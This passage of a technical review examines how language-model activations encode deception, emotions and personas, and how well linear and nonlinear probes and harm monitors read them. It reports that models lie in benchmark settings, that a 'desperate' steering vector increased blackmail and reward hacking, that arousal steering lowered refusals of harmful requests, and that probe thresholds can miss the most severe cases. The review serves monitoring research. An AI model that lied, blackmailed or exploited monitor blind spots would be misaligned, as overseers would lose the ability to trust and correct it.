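They tested this by drawing paths between the activations of two reasoning traces. The traces came from different dilemmas but had led to the same type of recommendation and the same letter. Each path followed an arc from one trace's last-layer activation just before the letter to the other's. The table gives the share of 192 paths along which the letter's probability stayed above 0.5 throughout. Noise at level 1 is scaled to the average length of the activations at the two ends.

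| Model | Noise | Honest paths | Deceptive paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 100% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1 | 89.6% | 85.4% |

A simpler explanation for why deceptive answers flip more often than honest ones is that they are less common. If we sample two answers to the same dilemma, "honest, then deceptive" is exactly as likely as "deceptive, then honest", so we should expect equal numbers of flips in each direction. If 80 percent of answers are honest, the deceptive group is a quarter the size of the honest group, so deceptive answers must flip at four times the rate, whatever shape the regions have. The same applies to rewording the dilemma if the original wording was itself an arbitrary choice.

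A single direction could also explain the effect of noise. Suppose a model recommends honesty whenever its activation scores above zero along one direction, and the scores are normally distributed with 80 percent above zero. Honest answers would then lie an average of 1.19 standard deviations from the threshold and deceptive ones 0.56, so the same amount of noise would flip deceptive answers more often.

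The paths between activations seem to be stronger evidence for separate regions, since 31 of Gemma's deceptive paths failed and none of its honest ones did. But if "last layer" means the output of the final block, only a normalisation step and a linear map remain, and gaps are impossible. The letter has a probability above 0.5 when

Σ exp(sⱼ − s) < 1

where s is the letter's score and the sum runs over all other tokens. The left side is a convex function of the normalised activation, so if the inequality holds at two points, it holds everywhere on the straight segment between them. Every exponent there is negative, and stretching a point on the segment back to the standard length makes the exponents more negative still. The inequality therefore holds along the arc as well.

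In that case, a path without noise can fail only if the letter's probability was already too low at one end. The failures would then mean that Gemma was less sure of some deceptive answers, which could happen without islands of deception. Gaps are possible only if the paths ran through an earlier point in the model. The noise results are also weak evidence for islands, because noise left the number of surviving deceptive paths in Gemma unchanged, and the difference in Qwen is small enough to be chance.

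A comparison within reasoning traces is more convincing. Yuan and colleagues made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. In Gemma 3 4B, runs of deceptive answers were shorter than runs of honest ones, even though the sample had equal numbers of traces that switched to honesty and to deception. This difference may still not be specific to deception, because the deceptive option is often the less conventional advice. Repeating the test on dilemmas unrelated to honesty would show whether unconventional answers are unstable in general.

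### Linear and nonlinear lie detectors

If honest and deceptive activations lay on opposite sides of a curved boundary, nonlinear detectors should do better than linear ones. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several types in July 2026. They tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves:

- In the identity lies, a model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
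- In the secret lies, it denies knowing the user's gender.
- In the wrong-answer lies, it gives a false answer to a hazardous question.
- In the denial lies, it denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

The table gives AUCs for Mistral Small 3.1 24B, first at a layer 20 percent of the way through the model and then at one 66 percent through. The two-dimensional detector follows Bürger and colleagues, and the polynomial one adds products of pairs of coordinates. The last column gives results for a linear probe trained on half of each test dataset, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

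| Lies | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Two-dimensional | Polynomial | Linear, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.66, 0.67 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.61 | 0.47, 0.38 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answer | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denial | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |
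| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The shape of the boundary mattered much less than the training data. A linear probe separated lies from honest answers well when it was trained on examples of the same kind, but no detector transferred reliably to other kinds. Of the four types of detector transferred in Gemma 2 27B, the polynomial had the best average, but its score of 0.56 was barely better than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, and a polynomial has many more weights to fit, so this is weak evidence against useful curvature.

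All four transferred detectors ranked the denial lies almost backwards. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to direct fabrications. The findings of Al Zami and colleagues point to the wording as a simpler cause. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 denial lies claimed not to know the answer, and a rule that checked only for such a claim had an AUC of 0.916. A probe that has learned to associate "I don't know" with honesty will rank these lies backwards.

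To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They had built honesty directions by having models play deceptive and honest characters. In Llama and Qwen, these directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

A different direction worked better. It comes from contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. Because it reflects whether the model can answer the question, it is evidence of what the model believes, not of any intent to mislead.

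A probe can be good at ranking deceptive cases above neutral ones and still miss most of them when its threshold is set to keep false positives low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a linear probe for falsification, but at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9 percent of the deceptive cases.

### Is honesty graded?

A model can be partly honest in several ways. Its statements can be closer to or further from the truth, and its replies can leave out more or less of what matters. It may also be only fairly sure that what it says is false. These properties can vary separately, so there may be no single scale of honesty that a line or curve could represent.

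Research on activations nearly always uses binary labels. *Telling FIBS* (2026) had a language model score answers on censored political topics from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, but kept only those above 90 or below 10, which discards the half-truths that would reveal a curve. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third class for statements that are neither true nor false, but this class is not a midpoint between the other two.

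Other studies distinguish kinds of deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) defines omission, fabrication and "pragmatic distortion" (technically true but misleading statements). Moustafa and colleagues trained separate linear probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best training set varied with the test dataset and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never the best. Each probe only had to separate honest from deceptive replies, so the experiment can't show whether the three kinds lie on a shared scale. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests they may not, because simpler kinds of deception probably rely on separate mechanisms.

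Existing graded measures of dishonesty describe behaviour. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses a language model to rate answers from 1 (the truth) to 10 (the best deceptive lie), and *LH-Deception* (2025) rates the severity of deception over long interactions. Both scales measure more than how false a statement is. The first also rewards skill at lying, and the second may reflect how much harm the lie does. There appears to be no published test of whether activations follow a line or a curve as dishonesty increases.

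Exaggeration would be a good place to start because researchers can measure it exactly. A prompt could give a used car's true mileage as 90,000 and instruct the model to tell a buyer 80,000, 70,000 and so on. The experiment would need to vary both the true and stated mileage so that the size of the lie doesn't simply track one of them. It would also need honest prompts with the same pairs of numbers. For example, a prompt could give a car's mileage now and at its last sale, and the buyer could ask for the older figure. Without these honest prompts, a probe could appear to measure the size of a lie when it only measures the difference between two numbers. If small and large lies form a single cluster that the honest prompts don't share, the model may represent lying as a yes-or-no property.

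## Emotions and character traits

Emotions and character traits matter for safety because changing them can change what a model does as well as its tone. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) summarises the effects of adding two of these vectors. The "desperate" vector made the model use blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) more often, and the "calm" vector made both less common. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) suggests that monitoring such vectors could give early warning of misaligned states.

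Persona vectors do the same for character traits. Common targets are sycophancy, evil and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil as malice towards humans, and hallucination as making up facts to seem knowledgeable. All these tools use a single direction for each emotion or trait.

### A circle made from steering vectors

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. In 1980, James Russell proposed arranging emotions along these two axes in a circle around a neutral centre. Anger is unpleasant and excited, sadness is unpleasant and calm, and relief is pleasant and calm.

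In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for this circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They used Reddit comments labeled for 27 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. They then reduced the 27 vectors to principal components and used regression to find the two directions that best matched the ratings. In Llama, the emotions' positions along these directions correlated at 0.97 with the valence ratings and 0.87 with the arousal ratings. The first component alone reached 0.89 for valence, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal.

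The emotion vectors formed a rough circle when plotted on these two axes. Sun and colleagues measured its roundness by dividing the vectors' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, so a perfect circle would have an infinite score. The scores were 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3 8B and 2.76 in Qwen3 14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, so the evidence for an empty middle is weak in the Qwen models.

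Sun and colleagues warn that the regression is built to pick directions that match the model's ratings of 27 words. They add that this doesn't guarantee a circle, because the vectors come from passages of text and the ratings from single words. But when the fit is this close, the plot will largely reproduce the ratings, which already form a ring. Llama's published ratings alone score about 5.7 on the same measure of roundness. Only two of the 27 words, "disappointment" and "sadness", have negative arousal ratings, so much of the lower half of the ring is empty.

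Replacing the model's ratings with human ones gave similar axes and a better fit for arousal, with a correlation of 0.95 in Llama. This shows that the models' ratings aren't unusual, but the fit still uses only 27 words. A stronger test used human ratings of 44,728 English words. The words' positions along Llama's axes had a correlation of up to 0.71 with human valence ratings, but only 0.23 with arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

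Steering gives separate evidence that the axes represent valence and arousal. On a scale from 1 to 5, steering Llama towards pleasantness along the valence axis raised the valence of its text by 0.75, and steering towards unpleasantness lowered it by 0.73. Steering along the arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 and hardly changed valence. But steering along the valence axis also raised arousal, by 0.49 towards pleasantness and 0.22 towards unpleasantness. Sun and colleagues attribute this to language itself, since people tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant text as more arousing.

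Moderate steering along the arousal axis also changed how often Llama refused harmful requests. Raising arousal cut refusals from 86.5 to 59.5 percent, and lowering it increased them to 93.5 percent. Raising arousal also made the model agree more often with users' political opinions. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that words that typically open a refusal, such as "can't", lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the plane, while words that open a helpful answer lie towards the opposite side.

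Sun and colleagues' results for single emotions don't fit this account well. Each of the six emotion vectors they tested increased refusals when added, including the one for excitement, which Llama rates as both pleasant and highly arousing. This may be because every emotion vector contains whatever separates emotional text from neutral text. They subtracted the average emotion vector before looking for the plane, so their axes exclude this shared part. Valence and arousal may therefore not account for everything an emotion vector does.

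### The 171 emotions in Claude and Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their axes without using human ratings, so their method doesn't build in a match between the two. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of the 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral dialogues varied most. The first principal component of the resulting vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66.

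*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this procedure in September on Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell generated the same number of stories with the model and design Anthropic had used. The table compares the two studies. Both compute the correlations on the 45 emotions that had human ratings from an older study.

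| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance along second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of first component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Despite the close match, Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. Arousal appeared reliably on the second component only from layer 27 of 46 onward, and only with the full set of emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal.

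Other models also have a robust valence axis and a fragile arousal axis. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, October 2026) reported correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for valence across six Gemma 2 models, but 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues tested two other models with stories from two generators. The best correlation for arousal was at most 0.21 with one set and above 0.40 with the other.

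Some of the valence axis comes from vocabulary. Hollowell rebuilt the vectors by averaging over words in Gemma's token-embedding table, which assigns each token a fixed vector before any layer runs. The rebuilt vectors still correlated with human ratings at 0.48 for valence, but only 0.18 for arousal, so the model has to compute arousal from context.

Hollowell also ran the vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents, which is closer to how a monitor would use them. The passages with the highest readings were usually emotional, but the highest single token often wasn't. About half the time it was a number, a punctuation mark, a function word or a space, compared with 66 percent for random directions. Averaging over a passage should therefore be safer than reacting to one token. Vectors for similar emotions also peaked in the same places. The 16 fear-related vectors behaved like a single detector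 for mentions of racing hearts, so a monitor could probably detect fear but not reliably tell "frightened" from "scared".

### A circle can be flat

The weekday circle discussed earlier defeats a single straight arrow because the quantity is the angle around the circle. With emotions, the quantities of interest are usually the two coordinates. Put four emotions on a circle of radius 1, with valence as the first coordinate and arousal as the second:

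- excitement at (0.71, 0.71)
- anger at (−0.71, 0.71)
- sadness at (−0.71, −0.71)
- calm at (0.71, −0.71)

On a circle of emotions with valence and arousal as its axes, adding the vector (1.41, 0) moves anger to excitement and sadness to calm. Both moves raise valence by the same amount and leave arousal unchanged. Separate linear probes can read valence and arousal. The circle lies in a flat plane with two straight axes, so finding it doesn't rule out linear readout or linear steering.

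The ring may reflect which emotions have names. If mild feelings have fewer names than strong ones, a plot of emotion words will have an empty middle even if the model's activations fill the whole disc. In that case the point halfway between anger and excitement, (0, 0.71), would be an ordinary state, and a straight path through it would do no harm. If activations avoid the middle, the same path would leave the manifold. Plotting activations for mild or mixed emotions would help tell these cases apart.

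The plane doesn't establish linearity either. In Gemma 2 27B, the first two components capture only 40 percent of the variance among the emotion vectors, so the vectors could lie along a curve in other dimensions without changing the plot. Comparing different emotions also reveals little about how the model represents degrees of one emotion. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Hollowell varied the strength of anger or desperation, for example, although anyone monitoring a model would need to know whether a reading twice as high means twice as much of the emotion.

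### A parabola and a detour through neutral

Choi and Weber found a different shape, a V with neutral text at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations for correct answers. They then trained a linear classifier to separate each pair of emotions, used its accuracy as the distance between the two, and plotted the emotions from these distances with multi-dimensional scaling. The larger Llama 3 70B gave a similar layout.

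Some psychologists prefer this V-shaped or parabolic layout to Russell's circle, because strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, tend to be arousing. The horseshoe effect could also produce this layout, especially because the distances are based on classifier accuracy, which can't exceed 100 percent, so they level off between very different emotions.

Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, so a horseshoe would place them close together, while a real arousal axis would separate them. Hollowell's results favour a real axis in Gemma 2 27B. The second component has "outraged" and "playful" near one end and "depressed" and "serene" near the other, and it correlates only weakly (0.24) with the strength of valence.

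Choi and Weber describe the nonlinearity as modest and conclude that straight-line methods remain a good approximation. They compared ordinary scaling with Isomap, which measures distance along a network of neighbouring points. Isomap preserved neighbours clearly better in one dimension, where it could unroll the V, but made little difference in two or more. The ratio of path distance to straight-line distance ran from 1.00 at the 10th percentile to 1.80 at the 90th in Gemma, and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. A path can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the ratios below 1 mean these distances can't be exact lengths in activation space.

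They also tested whether steering works better when it passes through neutral. They gave Llama 3 70B the prompt "Write one sentence" and steered it towards joy or anger. The direct method used the direction of a probe that separates the two emotions. The other method combined a direction from the starting emotion to neutral with one from neutral to the target. Three people, who didn't know which method had produced which sentence, rated 20 sentences per condition, 80 in total, on two scales from 1 to 10. On the valence scale, 5 meant neutral.

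| Steering | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Towards anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Towards anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering changed the tone as intended, but the anger sentences were barely intelligible and full of swearing. The detour raised the share of recognisable words in these sentences from 46 to 53 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choi and Weber call the result inconclusive.

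The experiment was also a weak test of following a curve. The neutral route seems to have added fixed vectors at every token, so it still shifted activations in a straight line. For example, if neutral is at (0, 0), anger at (−1, 1) and joy at (1, 1), the step from anger to neutral is (1, −1) and the step from neutral to joy is (1, 1). They add up to (2, 0), which is the direct step from anger to joy. The two methods differed only because they used probe directions scaled to length 1 instead of differences between averages. The prompt was also neutral, so the model presumably didn't start from anger or joy, and following the curve would have meant moving straight from neutral to the target.

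Emotion steering can also fail because two emotions have nearly the same direction. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that in a speech model, the difference-of-means directions for different high-arousal emotions were almost as similar to each other as directions for the same emotion computed from different speakers. A linear probe could still tell the emotions apart, but steering produced the labeled emotion only for the one emotion whose direction was distinct from the others.

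### Paths between personas

The strongest evidence for curved steering in this area concerns whole characters. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 descriptions of characters, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician". The models answered 40 questions about everyday situations as each character. For each character, the paper averaged the activations at the end of the answers and subtracted the average for the model without a character. The resulting points varied along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions.

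They then linked each character to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through this network. They weighted the steps so that a move in a direction where nearby characters rarely differ counts as longer. To measure curvature between two linked characters x and y, they used

curvature = 1 − W(x, y) / d(x, y)

where d is the distance between the two and W is the smallest average distance needed to move the neighbours of one onto the neighbours of the other. On a flat surface the two distances are equal and the curvature is zero. On a sphere the neighbours are closer together than the points themselves, so the curvature is positive, and on a saddle it is negative.

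Professional characters such as teachers and doctors mostly had positive curvature, while fictional characters had negative curvature. The difference remained when Xu and colleagues compared regions with the same number of characters. However, positive values can also arise when two characters are in the same tight cluster and share many neighbours, so this measure alone doesn't show that a smooth surface is curved.

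For steering, they compared a straight path between two characters with a smoothed path through the network. They sorted pairs of characters by the ratio of network distance to straight-line distance, and the table compares the quarter with the highest ratios to the quarter with the lowest. The first two rows are for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row shows how often each distance correctly identified which of two characters behaved more like a third. Guessing would score 50 percent. Coherence is the average similarity between a character's replies over 20 turns of dialogue.

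| | Highest ratios: straight | Highest ratios: curved | Lowest ratios: straight | Lowest ratios: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour identified | 58.9% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Coherence along path | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Human rating of naturalness (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.72 |

The curved path helped substantially for the pairs with the highest ratios. For the quarter of pairs with the lowest ratios, the two paths nearly coincide, so the choice hardly mattered. Xu and colleagues suggest using the curved path when the ratio is above 1.2, which is true of about 60 percent of random pairs.

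For the high-ratio pairs, coherence fell from 0.72 at the ends to 0.43 halfway along the straight path, but only to 0.66 halfway along the curved one. One pair ran from the pediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer, in a scenario where a colleague criticises their work in public. The model wrote that it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism" at the midpoint of the straight path, while its answer at the midpoint of the curved path calmly acknowledged the valid points and proposed a follow-up meeting to present its evidence.

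The ratio reflects both bending and weighting, because the network distance weights directions unequally and the straight-line distance doesn't. Even on a flat surface, two characters who differ in an unusual way would get a higher ratio than two who differ in a common way. A variant without the weighting still raised coherence for the high-ratio pairs from 0.58 to 0.65, about half of the full gain, which suggests that following the network helps even without the weighting.

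The benefit may not require a smooth manifold, because moving from one observed character to the next without smoothing still gave a coherence of 0.67. The curved path may do better than the straight one because its middle lies near some real character, such as a tactful manager, rather than in a gap between clusters.

The experiment also differs from how safety tools use persona vectors. Xu and colleagues moved between two complete characters, whereas a developer who wants less sycophancy usually starts from the model's normal state and subtracts a multiple of one vector. The experiment didn't test graded levels of evil or sycophancy, although researchers have tried a curved steering method called Curveball on traits such as power-seeking and rudeness.

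## Reading a graded quantity with a linear probe

Nobody has measured the shape of most safety-relevant scales, including degrees of harm and dishonesty, so a scale read with a linear probe could be curved. Geometry is enough to determine what kinds of error a curve would cause, but not how much those errors matter in practice. Measurements so far suggest that unrepresentative training data is a bigger problem than curvature.

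### Reading along a half-circle

Take the half-circle from the earlier toy example, where the value t, from 0 to 10, has the activation (cos(πt/10), sin(πt/10)). Suppose a probe reads along the straight line between the two ends, and we scale its score to be 0 at one end and 10 at the other. The score is then

5(1 − cos(πt/10)).

The reading rises with t throughout, so the order is right, but the spacing is uneven. It rises by 0.24 from t = 0 to t = 1 and by 1.55 from t = 4 to t = 5, more than six times as much. The readings are off by as much as 1.05, too low in the lower half of the scale and too high in the upper half.

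The problem barely lowers R², an ordinary measure of fit. A probe fitted by least squares to the eleven whole values from 0 to 10 reads along the same line and has an R² of 0.98, although it gives 0.76 for 0 and 9.24 for 10.

Uneven spacing matters more when activations are noisy. Suppose individual activations scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 radii in every direction, which is 0.5 on the probe's scale. The probe then separates level 4 from level 5 with an AUC of 0.99, but level 0 from level 1 with an AUC of only 0.64. Levels 0 and 1 are as far apart on the half-circle as levels 4 and 5, so a second probe trained only on levels 0 and 1 would also reach 0.99. The end-to-end probe separates them poorly because the curve runs almost perpendicular to the probe's direction near both ends. On a scale of harm, the probe would therefore have trouble distinguishing the most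 severe levels.

### When the order fails

A probe keeps values in order as long as the curve never turns more than 90 degrees away from the probe's direction. Exactly one direction meets this condition on a half-circle, and none does on a longer arc in the same plane. The table compares the half-circle with a scale spread over three-quarters of a circle, both read along the line between their ends. The last column is for a half-circle probe trained on only part of the scale, which we discuss below.

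| True level | Half-circle | Three-quarter circle | Half-circle, trained on 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.24 | −1.72 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −1.98 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.06 | −0.72 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 1.79 | 4.07 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| 6 | 6.55 | 8.21 | 5.58 |
| 7 | 7.94 | 10.72 | 5.92 |
| 8 | 9.05 | 11.98 | 5.92 |
| 9 | 9.76 | 11.72 | 5.58 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 4.95 |

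On the three-quarter circle, level 10 scores below levels 7, 8 and 9. An alarm set at a score of 11 would go off for levels 8 and 9 but not for level 10, the most severe.

Trained networks do contain curves that fold back. In a small network that encodes positions, Wurgaft and colleagues found that distant positions could lie close together in activation space. Distance along the output curve had a correlation of only 0.06 with straight-line distance between activations, but 0.99 with distance along the activation curve. A linear probe could still recover the order of the positions if the activations advanced steadily in some other direction, as a helix does along its axis.

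In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number so far in a list of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The vectors for the numbers formed a curve, but their positions along the first principal component rose almost steadily with the number. The model compared numbers mainly along that direction and used the rest of the curve to identify which number to report.

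A probe trained on these vectors predicted the number with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine of only 0.216 with the direction the model used for comparison. Two random directions in the model's 128 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.09. An accurate probe may therefore read the value mostly from coordinates that the model uses for something else.

### Alarm thresholds and extrapolation

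Curvature doesn't make a yes-or-no alarm less accurate if the probe's outputs keep the levels in the right order and the developer chooses the threshold from labelled examples. On the half-circle, any threshold between 7.94 and 9.05 on the probe's output separates level 8 and above from the lower levels.

Treating the score as the true value causes problems. An alarm set at a score of 8 goes off once the true level reaches about 7.05. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade that sends only middling scores to a slower model. In a cascade like that, cut-offs at scores of 2 and 8 would send on only requests with true levels from 2.95 to 7.05. Requests with true levels between 2 and 2.95 would pass without the second check that the developer intended.

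Small errors in a threshold also matter much more near the ends of the scale. Raising the threshold from 5 to 5.5 moves the true cut-off from 5 to 5.3. Raising it from 9.5 to 10 moves the cut-off from 8.6 to 10, so the alarm almost never goes off.

Extrapolation is more dangerous still. The last column of the table shows the scores from a least-squares probe trained on levels 0 to 5 of the half-circle. On those levels, the probe has an R² of 0.999 and is off by at most 0.07. Beyond them, its score peaks at 5.96 and then falls, so level 10 gets the same score as level 5. No test within the training range would reveal this, and extreme examples can be scarce, as they are among the rated prompts in PluriHarms.

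*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues, for vision models, that a linear probe can accurately read a quantity from any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one. High accuracy therefore does not show whether the values lie on a line or on a large curved manifold, and the difference may appear only on inputs unlike the training data.

### How much curvature costs in practice

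The most direct measurement comes from astronomy. Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, used linear probes to predict properties such as brightness and stellar mass from five image models' representations of 86,471 galaxies. They estimated how the surface formed by these representations bends. In a small neighbourhood of size s, the probe's mean squared error is approximately

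c² + s²‖δ‖² + ½s⁴‖Δ‖².

Here c is the average error, δ is the error in the slope, and Δ is the difference in curvature between the probe's reading and the true value. The last term grows with the fourth power of s, so curvature matters little over short distances and much more over long ones.

Lutterbach and colleagues then let the probe's weights adjust to the local bend. In one image model, this raised R² within neighbourhoods by only 0.006 to 0.010, and less than half of that gain came from curvature. Loosening the penalty on large weights raised the same model's overall R² much more, from 0.51 to 0.66. Removing the bend that a probe inherits from the surface made the local fit worse in at least 79 percent of neighbourhoods, presumably because training favours directions whose bend suits the label. But curvature should matter least within neighbourhoods, and on the half-circle the serious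 errors build up across the whole scale.

For language models, the closest evidence is a study of probes for social bias from September 2026. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, start from the fact that a linear probe measures straight-line distance. On a sphere of radius R, two groups that are a distance r apart along the surface are only 2R·sin(r/2R) apart in a straight line, which can't exceed the diameter. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, the best possible AUC for a linear probe is approximately

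Φ(straight-line distance / (√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two ends of our half-circle and a σ of 1, this gives 0.92. Using the distance along the curve instead would give 0.99.

A nonlinear probe may not recover that difference. When noise scatters two groups equally in all directions, no boundary separates them better than a flat one. Hai and Li confirmed this on artificial spheres. Even a detector that was given the exact sphere and measured distances along it did no better than a linear probe, with AUCs of 0.934 and 0.933 in one case.

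They also compared linear and nonlinear probes on six real models, including several sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes classified texts by which of two groups they were about, such as men or women, or Christians or Muslims. The share of texts that mentioned either group varied across 72 settings, each with 300 examples. The median AUC was 0.068 lower for a kernel support vector machine than for the linear probe, and 0.015 lower for a small neural network. The support vector machine never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005, and the neural network did so in only four settings.

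However, the nonlinear probes could not have done much better than the linear ones. In some settings, only 30 percent of the texts mentioned a group, and the rest had random labels. The chance that neither of two texts mentions a group is then 0.7², or 49 percent, and a probe can rank such a pair correctly only half the time on average. No probe can therefore exceed an AUC of 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755 on average, and linear probes scored 0.67 to 0.73. When every text mentioned a group, linear probes were nearly perfect.

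The labels also had only two values, and Hai and Li could not measure curvature precisely in the real models. Their result is good evidence that extra flexibility causes overfitting with 300 examples, but weak evidence that graded scales are straight. Curved boundaries also brought no reliable gain for the correctness probes and lie detectors discussed earlier, but those labels had only two values too, so the same limitation applies.

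### The case for richer probes

With far more data, nonlinear probes do slightly better. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained monitors for harmful prompts on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 training prompts, many of them written to get around safeguards. Their monitor starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds polynomial terms:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

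where z is the prompt's average activation and k runs from 2 to 5. The second-degree terms respond to pairs of coordinates, so they can bend the boundary. Oldfield and colleagues trained one degree at a time and kept the earlier terms fixed. A system can therefore stop after the linear score when a case is clear and compute the other terms only for doubtful ones. At suitable settings, this often matched the full polynomial for little more computation than the linear probe needs.

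The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The validation prompts are a random subset of the training collection, and the test prompts are a separate set.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
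| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe on the test prompts. The linear probe scored 10 to 12 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts, and the polynomial dropped by about as much. On this benchmark, the choice of prompts therefore affected the score roughly ten times as much as the shape of the boundary did. The polynomial's gains were larger for some kinds of harm, up to 10 percent in accuracy on certain models. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, where they expect polynomials to need stronger regularisation.

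Another approach uses several boundaries and flags an activation that crosses any of them. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to train such monitors for 14 categories of harm. In Qwen3.5 9B, two flat boundaries were enough for 12 of the categories, with accuracies of about 95 to 99 percent. However, they set the number of boundaries by how cleanly the harmful examples split into clusters. That measure is undefined for a single cluster, so the result doesn't show that one boundary would have been too few.

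Replacing the flat boundaries with cones raised accuracy on all categories together from 0.940 to 0.956. Uehara and colleagues attribute the lower figure to unequal scaling of the flat boundaries. During training, 9 of the 36 cones opened so wide that they became flat. All these tests used prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts. In a small moderation test on another model, adding the flat monitor raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5 to 89.3 percent.

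Several boundaries can also help when every scale is straight, for example if the severity of fraud and the severity of violence lie along different directions.

Some nonlinear probes do better than linear ones because they give some tokens more weight than others. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was right 88 percent of the time, and a linear probe 32 percent. The gain could come entirely from finding the right tokens. Attention probes also aren't always better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found them consistently worse than linear probes on averaged tokens in monitors designed to carry over between models.

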